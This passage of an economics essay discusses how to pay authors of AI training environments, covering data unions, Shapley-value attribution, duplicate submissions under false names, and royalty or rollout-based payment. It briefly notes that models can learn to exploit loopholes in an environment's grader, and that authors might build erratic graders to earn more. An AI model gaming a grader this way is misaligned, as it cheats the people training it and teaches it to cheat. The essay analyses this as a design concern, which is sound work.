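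They also argue that a few large buyers hold down the price. They cite an experiment on Mechanical Turk that varied pay at random and found an elasticity of labor supply well below one, meaning that a 1% pay cut drives away much less than 1% of the work. In standard monopsony theory, an employer facing an elasticity of $e$ earns the most by paying workers this share of the value they produce:

$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

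Someone who produces $100 of value earns $33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and $90 if it is 9. The experiment used short online tasks, and a tax lawyer with a practice to return to can probably refuse a low offer more easily than the workers who did those tasks.

### Data unions

A single user can't put pressure on Facebook by threatening to leave. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl therefore propose data unions, which would bargain for their members, certify the quality of their data and help them develop their skills. Members might log in to Facebook through the union's own platform, so that the union could cut off access during a strike. Facebook would lose advertising revenue as well as data, because the people who supply the data are also its audience.

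A Dutch group called Datavakbond, or "data labor union", formed in 2018 to negotiate with Facebook and Google, according to The Japan Times (2019). Its organizers hoped for millions of members but were still debating what to demand, Netkwesties reported in *Collective representation with first data labor union*.

A strike by environment authors would be weaker, because they are a small share of a laboratory's customers and the environments they have already delivered would keep working. They could do serious damage only if the laboratory urgently needed new tasks that nobody outside the union could write.

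Certification might be more useful to them. A union of accountants could attack each member's grader before she sold it and record whose graders withstood the attacks. This would give a careful author a reputation she could take from one vendor to the next. The union would be tempted to go easy on its members, though, so buyers would still need to check some of the work themselves.

### Small sums, privacy and bargaining power

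One objection to data wages is that one person's data is worth almost nothing. If a company wants to know the average length of a commute, each additional answer helps less, and the millionth doesn't help. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept this for simple estimates, but reply that modern AI keeps learning harder tasks as it gets more data, so the value of additional data may fall only slowly. Weyl has put a fair payment at about $1,000 per social media user per year, according to BigDATAwire's *Momentum Builds for a 'Data Labor Movement'* (2018). Environment authors don't depend on how this dispute is resolved, since laboratories already pay hundreds of dollars for a single task.

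Payment could also lead people to give up too much privacy, as Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) shows with a simple model. Suppose a user gets $2 of value from a better service by sharing her location but loses $3 worth of privacy. She would normally keep her location private, but she will share it if the company has to pay her $2 for it. Weyl told The Japan Times that unions could protect privacy by restricting what companies collect.

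In the same model, users might not end up with the money. Suppose a monopolist charges a user $10 a month for a service that is worth $10 to her. If a law forces it to pay her $3 for her data, it can raise the price to $13. If the service is free and funded by advertising, a required payment works more like a minimum wage. Users may gain, but the company will probably use less data.

This second objection hardly applies to environment authors, because a laboratory can't recover the fees it pays them by charging them more for something else. Weyl himself worries that people who give data away undercut those who want to be paid, and that worry does apply. An accountant will find it harder to sell an expense environment if a hobbyist publishes a similar one for free.

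In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2024) argues that internet users have the same weak bargaining position that labor law exists to correct, while agreeing with skeptics that posting a photo isn't what most people mean by work. Writing a grader is clearly work, so the skeptics' objection doesn't apply to it.

### Dividing value by contribution

If companies paid each person only what the last piece of data adds, they might pay almost nothing for a dataset worth millions. When two datasets are identical, removing either one makes no difference, so each would earn zero even though the buyer needs one of them.

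*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) avoids this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The Shapley value of an environment is the average amount it adds when environments are introduced one at a time in random order.

Suppose an expense environment is worth 4 on its own, a payroll environment is worth 6, and the two together are worth 8 because they teach some of the same skills. The expense environment adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its author receives the average, 3. The payroll environment adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its author receives 5. The payments always add up to the total value.

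With $n$ environments, the payment for environment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the set $S$, and the sum covers every set that leaves out $i$. Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a constant factor, this is the only rule that meets three conditions. Data that never changes the result earns nothing, two pieces of data that always contribute equally earn the same, and the payment for two tests is the sum of the payments for each.

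This rule can detect some bad data. When Ghorbani and Zou checked examples from lowest value to highest, they found the mislabeled ones early. They also valued patient data from 22 British health centers, and one center's data made predictions of colon cancer worse. A training environment that damaged a model could likewise receive a negative value. But if the model learned to exploit a loophole in the environment's grader, and the buyer's test had the same loophole, the environment would look valuable.

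*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes that copyright owners let developers train on their works in return for part of the revenue, with each owner's share based on Shapley values.

### Submitting the same environment twice

Suppose Ann and Ben have written identical expense environments. Either one is worth 6 to a laboratory, and a second adds nothing. Whichever arrives first adds 6 and the other adds zero, so averaging over the two possible orders gives Ann and Ben 3 each.

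Ann now submits a second copy under another name. Each of the three copies arrives first a third of the time and earns 2 on average, so Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 2. The data is still worth 6 to the laboratory, so Ann's gain comes entirely from Ben's share. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) use the same example in *A Marketplace for Data* to argue that a fair rule for digital goods must also resist copying.

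Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, compare the Shapley value with other rules, including the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value averages what an environment adds to each possible combination of the others, with equal weight on every combination. If there are three copies of an environment worth 6, the other two copies form four combinations, including the empty one. A copy adds 6 to the empty combination and nothing to the other three, so it earns 1.5.

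| Rule | Ann and Ben, one copy each | Ann, with two copies | Ben | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 each | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss if the environment is removed | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 each | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Banzhaf value, scaled up to pay out 6 | 3 each | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal shares for each verified owner | 3 each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The Banzhaf value removes Ann's reason to copy, but Ben still loses half of his income if she copies anyway. The payments also total less than the data is worth. If the laboratory scales them up to distribute the full 6, copying becomes profitable again.

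A fee of slightly more than 1 for every account after the first would stop Ann from copying, because a second copy gains her 1, a third 0.5 and a fourth 0.3. But the laboratory can charge this fee only if it knows which accounts are hers.

Another defense is to group similar submissions and treat each group as one. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests this on an artificial dataset with eight providers. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider who submitted duplicates under false names earned 1.74 times as much as she would have honestly. Grouping cut this to 0.96 times.

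Grouping alone wouldn't help Ben, because his honest environment is also identical to Ann's. All three copies would fall into one group, and the laboratory would still have to know that two of them belong to the same person.

Authors can also gain without copying anything, by submitting parts of their work under separate names. Suppose a replica of a website and a grader are worth 6 together and nothing apart, so their owners earn 3 each. If the website's owner submits the site and its data files under separate names, the laboratory needs all three pieces and pays 2 for each, so she earns 4. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the names on the submissions and make false names unprofitable in every case. In their experiment, a provider who split her data among three accounts earned 1.6 times her honest income, and checking for similar examples did not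 prevent this.

Deciding what counts as similar is also difficult. When Burnat and Davidson used too loose a standard, it merged honest providers' data and made splitting even more profitable. A strict standard worked for images but missed altered copies of news articles. Expense environments would be hard to judge, since two honest bookkeepers will probably both write about hotel bills, while a cheat can change every name and amount in a stolen task.

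### Measuring contributions to a large model

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every possible subset of the data. With 20 environments, that means more than a million training runs. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders and stop adding data once the improvements become negligible. This still requires a lot of retraining, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible for even moderately sized models.

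Random variation between training runs makes the problem worse. Suppose an environment raises a model's test score by 0.1 percentage points, and the scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. To measure the improvement with a standard error of 0.05 points, a laboratory would need 200 runs with the environment and 200 without it, which would cost far more than paying the author.

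Newer methods estimate contributions without retraining. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) builds on a method that adds up the effect of each piece of data at every step of a single training run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that an older family of shortcuts, called influence functions, is unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

Even when payments are calculated exactly, they depend on what the buyer chooses to measure. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) recalculated Shapley payments under several reasonable ways of scoring the same model, and most contributors' payments changed significantly. A buyer could therefore pick the score that suits it and still claim to follow the formula. For training environments, the choice of score might affect whether teaching honesty is given any value. For example, if the test counts only the expense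 claims a model completes, a task that teaches it to report a missing receipt may appear to have no value.

A laboratory can also reduce payments by training the model further, as Keating, Torp and colleagues showed in *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026). They trained a small language model on 20 books, treated five as free and divided an imaginary dollar among all 20 according to their estimated influence on the model's output. The other 15 books initially received 72 cents of it.

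The tested methods tend to give less credit to text the model already knows well, because seeing it again would change the model less. Training the model more on the authors' books therefore lowered the authors' pay by 9% under a method called TRAK. When the researchers also made the model partly forget the free books, the cut reached 62.5%. Another method, LoGra, was harder to manipulate, with a cut of 16.7%.

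The strongest version lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word in unseen passages by the paid authors from 68% to 48%, although a judging model could more easily identify whose work its writing resembled. A milder version cut pay by 36% and lowered accuracy to 58%. A laboratory might not accept such a loss of accuracy to save on pay, and the results may not carry over to large models. But a laboratory could reduce an author's pay without intending to, since extra training on valuable data is routine. If attribution worked the same way for environments, a bookkeeper could earn less because the model had learned so much from her tasks.

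### Codatta's promised royalties

Codatta, a data-sharing project, has tried a version of deferred payment. It uses a blockchain (a shared public ledger) to record who contributed what. With Binance Wallet, it collected food photographs and descriptions of the dishes. Dong, Muraoka and colleagues (2025) report in *MM-Food-100K* that more than 87,000 people contributed 1.2 million accepted items in six weeks without being paid in advance.

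Codatta published about a tenth of the collection and kept the rest to license. When a customer pays for a license, or for a product built with the data, an agreed share of the revenue is supposed to go to the dataset's contributors. Codatta would divide it among their digital wallets according to its records, with weights for quality and use.

The August 2025 paper doesn't document any payouts. It describes revenue sharing as starting when the dataset goes on sale, and automatic payment as a later plan. It doesn't give the contributors' percentage or the formula for the weights, so a contributor couldn't work out what a photo might earn.

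The payments could easily be small. If licenses brought in $1 million and half went to contributors, each would receive less than $6 on average, for about 14 items. That may be enough for someone who would have taken photos of her meals anyway, but an accountant who spends eight hours on an expense environment would be taking a much larger risk.

Codatta presents the lower risk for buyers as an advantage, but its proposal shifts that risk to the contributors. They also can't predict how useful their work will be to a particular buyer. After training on the photos, the model Qwen-Max reduced its average error in estimating calories from 126.5 to 104.2, while GPT-4o, which was already better, improved only from 98.7 to 95.8. A royalty based on improvement would therefore pay much more for the same photos if a weaker model used them.

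Royalties would not necessarily reward accurate descriptions either. Nearly half of the published photos show homemade food, for which portions and calories are uncertain, according to the paper. A wrong estimate can earn royalties until someone notices it, and so could a leaky grader in a training environment. Codatta relies on AI models to review submissions, and they may miss such errors.

### What could count as use of an environment

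Mercor, Prime Intellect, METR and UK AISI chose other ways to pay environment authors, so their programs don't show how authors would respond to payment by use. A laboratory or vendor that wanted to pay by use would first have to decide what to count.

| Measure | Who can see it | What it would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The vendor | Popular subjects and tasks that look good on delivery |
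| Rollouts | The laboratory | Tasks that stay in training for a long time |
| Improvement in the model | The laboratory, or an auditor with access to the model | Skills that the chosen test measures |
| Revenue from the model | The laboratory | Authors whose tasks go into a successful product |

Purchases are the easiest to count, because a vendor knows what it has sold. But laboratories often buy hundreds of tasks in one contract, and dividing the price by the number of tasks would ignore differences in their value, as counting patents does. A sale also happens before the laboratory has learned much about the graders.

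Vendors usually know less about what laboratories do with the rollouts afterwards. According to Barber and Denain, some laboratories collect the successful rollouts from an environment and train models to imitate them. At one cent per rollout, a laboratory that ran a task 64 times would owe the task's author 64 cents, but it could reuse the successful attempts for years. A contract that pays by rollout would need to cover this reuse separately.

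The vendor could count rollouts itself by running the environment on its own servers, but it would then learn what the laboratory was training its models to do, which laboratories try to keep secret. An independent auditor could check the laboratory's records instead. Because the laboratory decides what to run, authors couldn't easily inflate the count with bots the way Michael Smith did with his songs, though they might be able to on a public hub.

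Paying by use could reward the wrong tasks even if laboratories count uses accurately. This is an inference from how laboratories select tasks, not an observed result. Suppose a laboratory runs each task 16 times per training step, pays the task's author one cent per rollout and drops the task once the model's pass rate reaches 70%. The author earns $16 for a clear, well-built task that the model masters in 100 steps, but $160 if she makes the task so confusing that the model needs 1,000 steps.

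A task's author could earn even more from an erratic grader. If the grader gives the wrong verdict at random 35% of the time, a model that always succeeds has a measured pass rate of only 65%, so the task never reaches the 70% limit and the laboratory keeps running and paying for it. A filter that removes groups whose scores are all identical won't remove the task, because nearly every group of 16 will contain both passes and failures.

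Payment by rollouts would discourage some other flaws. If a grader has an obvious loophole, the model may soon pass every time, and the laboratory will drop the task, which ends the author's payments. The author therefore has a financial reason to close such loopholes before delivery. If the model does find one, however, it will have learned to cheat before the laboratory drops the task.

A limit on paid rollouts would reduce the payment for slow or erratic tasks. If the laboratory paid for no more than 2,000 rollouts, the clear task would still earn $16 and the others at most $20. The laboratory could also run a grader several times on the same attempt and reject the grader if its result changed. This would catch graders that make random errors, but not those that make the same mistake every time.

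Improvement in the model is closer to what the laboratory wants to buy, but measuring it brings back the problems of cost, chance and the choice of test. Revenue depends even less on an author's work, since a model may sell well because of its price or marketing. If a laboratory promised many authors a percentage of its revenue, the royalties could also add up, as they do with patents.

A renewable license might be a better compromise. A laboratory could pay $300 for the first year of an environment and $100 for each further year it wanted to train new models on it. The vendor would see every renewal without seeing any rollouts, and could pass part of the fee to the author. The laboratory probably wouldn't renew an environment that had become too easy for models or that they had learned to cheat, so the author would have a reason to maintain it. The laboratory would have to report honestly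 when it stopped using the environment, but an auditor could check that much more easily than the number of rollouts.
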